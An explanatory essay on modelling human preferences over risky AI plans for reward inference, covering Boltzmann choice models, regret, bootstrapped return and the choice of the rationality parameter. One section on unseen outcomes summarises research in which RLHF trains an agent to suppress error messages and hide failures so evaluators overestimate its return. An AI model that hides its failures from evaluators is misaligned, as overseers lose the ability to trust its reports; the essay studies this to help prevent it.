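# Modelling human preferences over risky plans for AI systems

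## Uncertain plans, human choices and reward inference

Reward inference uses people's choices to work out what they want. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is. An AI system can then search for the behaviour that scores highest. Developers of language models rely heavily on reward inference in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward function to their judgements. The method is harder to apply when people compare plans, meaning courses of action that an AI system could take, because many plans have uncertain outcomes, some of them rare and severe. A person who rejects a plan may think its bad outcome is terrible, may think it is likely, or may have misread the question, and their answer is the same in all three cases.

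Writing the reward function by hand would avoid the problem, but for most tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent never finished the course because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles.

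A designer could also skip rewards and train the system to copy what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann say this falls short when the system must outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, emphasise new environments. The designer often does not know where the system will work, and a reward function, unlike a record of past behaviour, lets it make new plans there.

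The evidence for reward inference comes mostly in two forms. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the designer looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour; this is inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, the person picks one of two options, which works even when people could not do the task themselves but can tell when it is done well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both as choices from a set of options. For a comparison, the set is the two options shown. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory (sequence of states and actions) that the person could have produced. Nobody observes this second set, so the designer may get it wrong. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes somebody who crosses a city by taxi because she thought only of taxis and walking, although a friend's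 bicycle would have been faster. An algorithm that assumes she considered the bicycle may infer that she enjoys taking taxis.

### Why inference needs a choice model

The taxi mistake comes from a wrong choice model, the full assumption that links a person's reward function to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behavioural data makes such an assumption unnecessary. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The same behaviour also fits a person who wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses the worst way to get it.

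More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the designer knows the behaviour completely. A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, and that the reversed pair is about as complex as the sensible one. Some assumption about how people choose therefore has to come from outside the data. However, the theorem allows any planner, so it does not show how well inference works once the designer has chosen a reasonable one.

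Hong and colleagues constructed cases with continuous actions in which the true choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed ones but the inferred reward is badly wrong. These cases are adversarial, because they place the person's bias at exactly the actions in the data set. If the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, however, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice model. The researchers also describe a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, so a designer cannot assume it holds.

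### A plan as a lottery

Decision theorists analyse an uncertain plan as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, written {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}. In the running example, which is hypothetical, an AI agent must migrate a database. The slow plan is worth 6 for certain, so its lottery is {6, 1}. The fast plan has a 0.9 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.1 probability of losing the records, which is worth −20, so its lottery is {10, 0.9; −20, 0.1}.

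Those numbers are returns, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The expected return of a plan is the average of its possible returns, weighted by probability. The fast plan's expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, one more than the slow plan's.

The example gives everyone the probabilities, but real plans seldom come with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes choice under risk, where the probabilities are given, from choice under uncertainty, where people must supply their own. Its example is a mountaineer who has weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to the day of the climb. Someone comparing two migration plans without stated odds has to make the same kind of judgement, so the designer must infer that person's beliefs as well as their reward.

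Expected return is only one way to value a lottery. Expected utility theory first passes each outcome through a utility function u and averages afterwards:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function u. The preferences must rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, respond continuously to probabilities, and not depend on whatever two lotteries have in common. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

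That freedom lets us assign a utility of 0 to losing the records and 1 to the fast plan succeeding. The fast plan then has an expected utility of 0.9, so a person's choice depends on whether her utility for the slow plan's certain return of 6 is above or below 0.9. If her utility rises in a straight line with return, 6 has a utility of 26/30, or about 0.87, and she takes the fast plan. If her utility curve lies above that line and gives 6 a utility of 0.95, she takes the slow plan.

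A curve of that shape is concave, meaning that each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. In expected utility theory, a person is risk-averse exactly when their utility curve is concave. If a designer equates utility with return, the two averages are equal and the imagined person is indifferent to risk itself.

The definition uses one curve to represent two different motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares a coffee lover who cannot tolerate a second cup with another who would enjoy every cup equally but wants a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin-flip between none and two, so expected utility theory must assign them the same concave utility function. The entry also notes that typical people do not conform to the theory, which is why psychologists and economists have developed descriptive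 alternatives such as prospect theory.

### The Boltzmann model

A way of valuing plans does not yet predict anyone's choices, since people who agree that one plan is better will sometimes pick the other. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) identifies as the most common model of human feedback in reward learning. Write V(c) for the value of option c. With any number of options, the probability of choosing c is

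$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta V(c'))}$$

and with two options, a and b, this reduces to

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(V(a) - V(b)))}$$

The two-option form is also called logit or Bradley-Terry. Jeon and colleagues take V to be expected reward, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) writes the formula with expected utility.

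The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people choose the higher-valued option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. In the database example, the fast plan is worth 7 and the slow plan 6. The model predicts that 62% of people choose the fast plan at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and above 99% at β = 5. If a third plan worth 5 is added, the shares at β = 1 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The fast plan is still about 2.7 times as popular as the slow one, because in this model the ratio between two options' shares doesn't depend on the other options.

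The predictions depend only on differences in value multiplied by β. Adding 100 to every outcome doesn't change them, and neither does doubling every reward while halving β. A β of 1 is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

People's errors help the designer infer how strongly they prefer one plan to another. If everybody always chose the better plan, a majority for the fast plan would show that it is better but not by how much. The Boltzmann model assumes that people make more mistakes when the plans are close in value, so a 73% majority corresponds to a gap of about 1 (at β = 1). The estimated strength of a preference is therefore only as reliable as this assumption about errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters when a person is still learning to act well. If the designer assumes only that the learner's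 accumulated regret stays small, the data reveal the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else. If the designer instead assumes Boltzmann choice, there are guarantees on the whole reward function, provided the learner visits the states often enough.

The exponential choice rule is a version of one in Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. According to Decision Science News, Luce's rule says that the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the options' strengths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy and fitted it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the two-option formula to people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, summing the reward over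 each clip.

### Two parts, each of which can be wrong

The Boltzmann formula does not specify how to calculate V, which matters a great deal when plans are uncertain. A choice model has a valuation rule, which turns an uncertain plan into a single value, and a noise model, which turns differences in value into choice probabilities. The claim that people are Boltzmann-rational in expected return combines expected return as the valuation rule with Boltzmann noise, and either part can be wrong on its own. A designer who gets one of them wrong may infer the wrong reward, or may be too confident or not confident enough in the inferred reward.

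The first case concerns the valuation rule, with the noise exactly Boltzmann at β = 1. If people treat the one-in-ten chance of losing the records as if it were one in six, they value the fast plan at 5, and only 27% choose it. A designer who assumes expected return, and already knows the values 6 and 10, can explain the 27% only by inferring that lost records are worth −40, when the true figure is −20. This error also affects decisions that involve no risk. If a recovery job is certain to save the records but reduces the return by 30, the AI agent would choose it, while the people whose answers it learned from would rather lose the records.

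Now suppose people value everything correctly but the noise model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. Such raters pick the better option at most 95% of the time, so about 5% will choose a plan that is certain to destroy the records over the slow plan. Under the plain Boltzmann model with β = 1, a 95% majority implies a gap in value of about 3, but the real gap is 26. With the slow plan's value fixed at 6, the designer concludes that losing the records is worth about +3, a mildly good outcome.

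A single question of this kind is an extreme case, and a designer who fitted many questions together would probably notice something odd. But more data of the same kind does not guarantee a correct reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four possible answers to a prompt, in two pairs, with preferences that no logistic model can reproduce. Comparisons between the pairs favour one pair on a log-odds measure, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives that pair the lower average, even with unlimited data. The example proves that such a reversal can happen, but does not show how often real preferences have this structure.

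A designer can infer the right reward and still have too much or too little confidence in it after misjudging how reliably people choose. Jeon and colleagues describe the designer's learning as a Bayesian update: the new probability of each candidate reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability it assigned to the observed choice. Suppose the designer thinks lost records are equally likely to have a value of −20 or −40, and seven out of ten people choose the slow plan. If the designer sets β, the assumed reliability of people's choices, to 1, the probability of −40 rises to 98%. The same ten answers raise it to only 69% with β = 0.2, and to more than 99.999% with β = 3.

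If those ten people were inflating the one-in-ten risk, −40 is wrong, and asking a thousand more would only make the designer more confident in it. Being both wrong and confident is the more troubling combination, and current practice does little to prevent it. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, RLHF typically treats β as a fixed constant, so any departure from the reward counts as uniform random noise, even though cognitive biases push many people the same way. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a bias, and lowers β for the suspect ones. This makes a biased answer count for less, but as long as β stays above zero, the answer still pulls the reward in the direction of the bias.

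## Choosing what people judge and what their answer is taken to measure

Before fitting a choice model, a designer must decide what to show people and what to ask them. For the two database migrations, people could watch a recording of one attempt at each plan, read the odds, or look through a batch of past attempts. They might then judge how well an attempt turned out, how sensible the decision was, or how promising things looked when the recording stopped. The Boltzmann formula can take any of these as the "value" of an option, but the inferred reward depends heavily on which one the designer assumes.

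### One outcome, stated odds or repeated samples

Comparison studies often show one realised trajectory per option, like the video clips Christiano and colleagues used. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a robot moving among pedestrians, where the same action can end in many different ways. They had to simulate each action 50 times to estimate its spread of outcomes.

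A single trajectory doesn't show the risk the agent took. Suppose people compare the slow migration with one randomly chosen recording of the fast one. Nine times out of ten, the recording ends well, with a return of 10 against the slow migration's 6, and at β = 1 the Boltzmann model predicts that 98% of people prefer it. One time out of ten, the recording shows the records being lost, and practically nobody prefers it. Overall, people prefer the fast plan in 88% of the comparisons, although only 73% would choose it if they judged the whole lottery by its expected return.

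The 88% also hardly depends on how bad the loss is. If lost records were worth −200 instead of −20, the fast plan's expected return would drop to −11, but the plan would still win 88% of the comparisons, because people already reject almost every recording of a loss at −20. Analysing the recordings one by one doesn't help much. Under the model, only about one person in 200 billion would prefer the recorded loss to the slow plan at −20, so in practice this comparison can't be used to tell −20 from −200.

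Stating the odds makes the risk visible, if the designer knows them. But people decide differently when they read the odds (decisions from description) than when they learn them by watching outcomes (decisions from experience). According to *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, people overweight rare events when they read about them and underweight them when they learn from experience. Researchers conventionally call an event rare if its probability is below 20% (*Context dependency in risky decision making*), so the one-in-ten chance of losing the records counts as rare. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination. Parents who read the odds of a bad reaction may overweight them, while doctors who rely on the patients they have seen may underweight them.

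The difference is large enough to matter for reward inference. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* cites a meta-analysis in which choices differed between the two formats by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe, and by 7 points when both were risky. The migration question offers a risky option and a safe one. If describing the odds cut the fast plan's share by 18.7 points, from 73% to 54%, a designer who assumed expected return would infer that lost records are worth about −28 instead of −20. Nobody has measured the gap for plans by AI systems, but researchers have also found it in medical judgements and financial risk-taking, so it probably applies to such plans too.

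*Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, a review, gives two explanations of the gap. People who sample only a few outcomes may never see the rare one, and if they do see it, they have often seen more common outcomes since, and they give those recent outcomes more weight. Someone who watches ten random recordings of the fast migration has a 35% chance of seeing no loss. A designer can prevent this by showing nine successes and one loss, but that may not close the gap. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a gap even for equally likely outcomes, which people are unlikely to miss. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* (Kopsacheilis, 2017) describes a later laboratory experiment in which some participants were given a table of the outcomes they had already sampled. The table changed how they searched, and the experiment as a whole still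 found a significant gap.

### Three scores that an answer could reflect

Researchers usually show a segment, a short stretch of a trajectory that runs through states s₀ to s_T with actions a₀ to a_{T−1}. The most common assumption is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards they see:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two driving segments that cast doubt on the assumption that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second segment's partial return below the first's, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

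The researchers propose that people judge the quality of the decisions. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Regret adds up what each action gives away:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

A segment of perfect decisions has zero regret, however badly it turns out. Some researchers use cumulative advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

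Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate of what is still to come:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here V is the return this person expects from the final state, given their beliefs about how the environment works and what the agent will do. It has no star because the estimate need not be correct.

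These distinctions have mattered little in training language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that most of that work treats each answer as a single-step decision, which effectively removes the differences between the scores. The differences reappear when people judge part of a longer plan, or a plan whose outcome depends on chance.

### A lottery ticket that wins

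Suppose an agent can decline a lottery ticket, for a return of 0, or buy it for 2. The ticket has a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 100, and nothing happens after the draw. Buying has an expected return of 0.01 × 100 − 2 = −1, so the agent should decline.

| What people see | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent buys, and the segment ends before the draw | −2 | −1 | −1 |
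| The agent buys and wins | 98 | −1 | 98 |
| The agent buys and loses | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The bootstrapped return of −1 assumes a viewer who knows the odds and so expects 1 from the draw. Once the draw is over, bootstrapped return includes the full effect of luck, as partial return does. At β = 1, both scores predict that nearly everyone prefers the winning ticket to declining. Regret predicts that only 27% prefer a ticket to declining, whether the ticket wins or loses.

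If viewers judge decisions but the designer assumes partial return, the reward function that fits their answers exactly has the ticket costing 1 and the prize worth nothing. An agent with this reward rightly declines the ticket, but it would also decline if the chance of winning rose to one in ten, when buying would have an expected return of 8. A reward function is supposed to be useful in new environments, and this one fails there because it has the old odds built into it.

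The opposite mistake is to assume that viewers judge by regret when they are judging outcomes. The regret model must give winning and losing tickets the same score, so if the data set contains mostly wins, buying a ticket will look like a good decision.

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on partial return can fail to show whether a risk is worth taking, even with unlimited data. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a win or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The agent should take the risk if the win is 11 and avoid it if the win is 9. But someone who always prefers the segment with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third in both cases. Someone who judged by regret would prefer the risky action when the win is 11 and the safe action when it is 9.

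If people make Boltzmann errors, how often they make them also carries information about the size of the prize, but this does not always help in practice. Knox and colleagues simulated small grids where the agent could enter a safe cell worth 50 or a risky cell with two equally likely rewards. Each choice model learned from 3,000 simulated answers that followed its own assumptions. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in every grid. When the risky cell's rewards were 1,000 and −50, making it well worth entering, the partial return model failed in all ten grids, with or without errors in the answers. When the rewards were 100 and −1,000, it failed in all ten if the answers had no errors and succeeded in all ten if they did.

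### What people did in the delivery grid

To find out which score describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game. A van on a ten-by-ten grid earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The instructions told people to maximise profit, so the researchers knew the true reward function. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long.

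The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The remaining participants are more likely to have understood the game, but the filter also removed the people who made the most obvious mistakes. Their removal may partly explain why adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve the fit of any model.

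Knox and colleagues measured fit by cross-entropy loss on answers held back from fitting, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693, the partial return model 0.620 and the regret model 0.573. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the answers people gave. The regret model describes the answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference in fit may be smaller in ordinary data.

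A more flexible model, with separate weights on the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state, did even better, with a loss of 0.548. In a grid without chance events, partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the final state almost as much weight as the rewards they had seen, which is strong evidence against partial return. Their weight on the starting state was about halfway between regret's −1 and bootstrapped return's 0, so the study is weaker evidence for regret over bootstrapped return than its main comparison suggests. However, regret matched or beat a version of bootstrapped return when the researchers used each to learn rewards.

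When trained on all the data, the partial return and regret models both produced near-optimal driving, and with smaller samples the regret model did so more often. But the researchers had collected some of the data to help the partial return model. When they used only the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, the partial return model produced a policy worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy was almost perfect. In that stage, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended, so adding a constant to the reward for every move did not change the partial return model's predictions. The model could therefore learn a positive reward for moves that should have had a negative one, and an agent would then get more reward by wandering than by reaching its destination. The researchers fixed this by adding segments that ended early.

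The main limitation for risky plans is that nothing in the delivery grid depends on chance, so the 1,812 answers cannot show whether people give credit for luck. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that using regret means assuming people prefer the better decision even when a worse one pays off. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest a variant of regret that does not correct for luck, calculated as V\*(s₀) minus the sum of the partial return and V\*(s_T). The winning lottery ticket then has a regret of −98, far better than the best available decision.

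### When people are wrong about what happens next

Another weakness of regret is that the designer must assume people know which decisions are best. Marklund and Van Roy object that AI systems are often useful precisely because people don't know this. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One segment moves the robot one step left, to the edge, for a penalty of 1. The other moves it two steps towards the treasure, for a penalty of 2. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first segment as a short cut.

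Suppose the grid does not wrap around, and the designer knows this. If the designer assumes regret, the answer can only mean that the person sees something valuable on the left, so the robot learns to head for the wall. If the designer assumes bootstrapped return instead, the answer can also mean that V is high at the left edge while the reward there is low. The designer then discards V, keeps the reward and plans with the correct map.

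The lottery ticket shows how the same error affects risk. A viewer who thinks the chance of winning is one in twenty expects to gain 3 by buying, so declining has a regret of 3 for them. A designer who assumes regret and uses the true odds will infer that the prize is worth 500 instead of 100, because 0.01 × 500 − 2 = 3. If the designer assumes bootstrapped return instead, the viewer's optimism goes into V, and the designer can learn the value of the prize from segments that show the draw.

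Marklund and Van Roy support bootstrapped return with a theorem that rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function ranks all lotteries over infinite trajectories by expected total reward, with future rewards discounted by a factor that approaches 1. The second is that a person holds a single belief about how the agent and the environment will behave, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over futures that would follow from it under that belief. The belief can be wrong, but it must imply that how a segment ends does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

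If both axioms hold, some reward function r and value function V reproduce all the person's preferences between segments through bootstrapped return. Any r that does this, paired with any V, also ranks the lotteries correctly. The proof works because the imagined future changes the recovered reward only by a constant, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of infinite trajectories.

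For risky plans, the first axiom deserves the most scrutiny. The theorem extends preferences from segments to lotteries without anyone comparing two lotteries, which is possible only because the axiom already specifies how people value them. Marklund and Van Roy explain that a long trajectory can stand in for a lottery, with the share of time spent in each state serving as its probability. A system that fails for a tenth of its running time is then equivalent to one with a one-in-ten chance of failing permanently. Many people would reject that equivalence, as would anyone who overweights small probabilities.

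The focus on the long run creates two further problems in handling severe outcomes. First, the plan with the higher average reward per step is always preferred, so a disaster with a finite loss matters only if the averages are equal. Second, believing that lost records stay lost and safe records stay safe violates the condition on long-run frequencies. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states to the model can accommodate some preferences that break the second axiom, but a designer would have to check whether this works for the losses in question.

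The experiment simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the estimates of what would follow each segment then cancel and only the rewards within the segments matter.

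Bootstrapped return is also the safer assumption when the designer isn't sure what people are judging. The model can still find a correct reward if people judge by partial return, because it can set V to zero everywhere. It also works if they judge by regret, as long as their beliefs are correct. Assuming partial return when people look ahead can be much worse. Suppose action A has a reward of 0 and leads to a state that people value at 1, while action B has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state they value at −1. People prefer A, and if such pairs are common enough in the data, the designer will wrongly conclude that A has the higher reward.

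### Outcomes that people don't see

All three scores assume that people can see the segment they are judging. With AI agents they often can't, because much of the work happens in the background or in logs too long to read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only observations o and has a belief B about which trajectory s produced them. The evaluator makes Boltzmann choices based on the return G that they expect under this belief:

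$$\text{apparent return}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If the designer assumes that the evaluator saw everything, standard RLHF learns this apparent return and trains the agent to increase it. In the database example, suppose a lost record normally produces an error message, but the agent can suppress it. Evaluators who see a clean log think there is a 5% chance that a record was lost, so they value the run at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. An agent that always suppresses errors appears to earn 8.5 on every run. An agent that leaves them visible appears to earn 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.65 on average, which is less than the 6 from the slow plan. Training therefore favours using the fast plan and hiding its failures, even though hiding them saves no records.

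Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent makes evaluators overestimate its return more and its apparent return rises. In overjustification, the agent gives up real return to stop evaluators from underestimating its return. In their example, an agent installs software with a long, unwanted log because evaluators would otherwise suspect that it had skipped the job. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that is optimal for the apparent return but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults, compared with a policy that is optimal only for the true return. Both faults can occur even if the agent did not cause the bad outcome. In one of their mathematical examples, the agent learns to hide bad luck and to give up real return to reveal good luck.

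Modelling the evaluator's beliefs helps, but it cannot recover information missing from the display. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, evaluators' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. Some reward functions that fit the data perfectly would still reward the agent for suppressing errors. In four small simulations where standard RLHF led to the wrong behaviour, a method given the evaluator's exact beliefs led to the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Outside a simulation, the designer would also have to estimate the beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

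### Teaching people what to judge

A designer can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of getting people to judge by either partial return or regret. One gives them the information they need to apply the chosen score, another trains them to use it, and a third changes the wording of the question. Changing the wording moved answers towards whichever score it was meant to encourage, but the effect was statistically significant only for some scores in some settings. Giving people the information is a proof of concept, because the designer must already know the reward function to calculate the scores.

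Training looks the most practical of the three. For risky plans, it has to include the odds and the alternatives, because nobody can judge a gamble's regret without them. But if the designer wants to know how much risk people will accept, teaching them to compare expected returns replaces the attitude to risk that the question was meant to measure. It is safer to teach people what they are judging, such as the decision or the outcome, and let them decide how much a bad outcome should count.

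### Which score suits which display

For recordings of single outcomes, bootstrapped return is the best default. People will probably react both to what they see and to where it seems to be heading, and a fitted value function V can account for mistaken expectations. Where possible, both recordings should end in the same state or run until nothing more can happen, because partial return is then enough. The designer should treat the answers as evidence about the value of outcomes, not as judgments of the plan, and let the agent's planner handle the probabilities.

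When people read a plan with its odds, they judge it before the outcome is known, so the designer should score the whole lottery. For a single choice from a common starting point, regret and expected return make the same predictions: the fast migration beats the slow one by 1 on either score. If people's answers still differ from these predictions, the difference must be due to their attitude to risk, their reading of the probabilities or noise, which makes this display the most useful one for studying risk. For longer segments, the designer should assume regret only if the evaluators know the task well and have been asked explicitly to judge decisions. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, assuming regret when the answers followed partial return did more damage than assuming partial return when they followed regret.

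When people judge a plan from repeated samples of its outcomes, the designer should record which outcomes each person saw and calculate the plan's value from those, since someone who saw ten successes was in effect judging a safe plan. If people cannot see everything that matters, the designer should first try to show them more, for instance by checking the database itself on a sample of runs instead of relying on the agent's log.

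The designer needs both recordings and described plans for the migration decision. Recordings that include a loss can show what people think of losing the records, and described plans can show how large a chance of that loss they will accept. Using both also provides a check, because if a value for lost records fits one set of answers but not the other, that suggests the designer has misunderstood what people were judging.

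## Modelling noise in people's choices

People give inconsistent answers even when they know exactly what they are judging. The Boltzmann model uses those inconsistencies to measure the difference in value between two plans, so its assumption about errors needs closer examination.

### Where the exponential formula comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a person who does well enough on average. Let r(c) be the reward of option c. A perfect chooser would always get the highest reward available, and this person falls short of it by an average of ε:

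$$\sum_c P(c)\, r(c) = \max_c r(c) - \varepsilon$$

Many sets of choice probabilities satisfy this equation. The principle of maximum entropy picks the set with the highest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The argument is that any other set would build in information about the person that the designer does not have. To find the maximum, attach a multiplier β to the equation above and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The derivative for each option must then be zero:

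$$-\log P(c) - 1 + \beta\, r(c) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for P(c) gives a distribution proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is the Boltzmann model. The size of the shortfall determines β. β is infinite if there is no shortfall, zero if the shortfall is the same as from choosing at random, and negative if it is larger than that.

Suppose three migration plans are worth 7, 6 and 5, and a person's choices average 6.575. She might choose the best plan 57.5% of the time and the middle one otherwise, or the best plan 79% of the time and the worst one otherwise. The maximum-entropy distribution with this average is 67%, 24% and 9%, which is also what the Boltzmann model gives at β = 1. With only two plans, the average alone determines the probabilities.

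The derivation gives a designer a model to assume when the average shortfall is the only thing known about a person, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, can lead to different choices from the Boltzmann model, although Jeon and colleagues call the two equivalent. For example, someone who looks through the three plans in random order and takes the first one worth at least 6 will choose the top two equally often and never the third. The Boltzmann model with the same average reward of 6.5 predicts about 62%, 27% and 12%.

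The derivation also does not justify using the same β for every question. If a person loses 0.1 on average in every two-option question, she picks the better option 90% of the time when the options differ in value by 1, so β is 2.2. When they differ by 10, she picks it 99% of the time, so β is 0.46.

### Why designers use it anyway

The model has one noise parameter, β, which designers can often fix at 1, letting the scale of the rewards adjust. It is easy to fit when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the log-likelihood of people's comparisons is then concave in the weights and a hill-climbing algorithm can't get stuck on a lower peak. The same formula covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and the decision to switch a robot off, so a designer can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods.

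Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, fitted many combinations of valuation rule and noise model to people's choices between gambles and favoured one that pairs logit noise with a valuation rule from prospect theory. This result supports the Boltzmann model's assumption about noise, but not its assumption that people value options by expected return.

A noise model with these advantages is a sensible place to start. The difficulties begin with choosing β.

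### What β does to reward information

Suppose option A's reward is 1 higher than option B's under one hypothesis and 1 lower under another. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−β)) under the first hypothesis and 1/(1 + exp(β)) under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β), so a single choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5.

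Now suppose A is ahead by 1 but people are unreliable, with a β of 0.5. Each person chooses A 62% of the time, and if five people answer, there is a 28% chance that most will choose B. If the vote is three to two for B, a designer who uses the correct β becomes 62% confident in the wrong hypothesis, while one who uses β = 5 becomes more than 99% confident in it.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues propose measuring β instead of assuming it. They tell people which reward function to pursue, record their choices, and find the β that makes those choices most likely. For instance, if the rewards of two options differ by 2 and people choose the better one 80% of the time, the estimate is ln(4)/2, or about 0.7.

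Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people in small grids, using 20 calibration answers for each type of feedback. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much better rewards than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They explain this with a bound. If somebody picks an option that is worse by d, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βd), so one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function when the assumed β is high.

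They advise erring towards a low β. This makes sense for a designer with few answers, but part of the argument for it is wrong. They claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the designer assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With it included, a hypothesis that puts the chosen option ahead by 10 always has a higher likelihood than one that puts it ahead by 1, even if 1 is correct.

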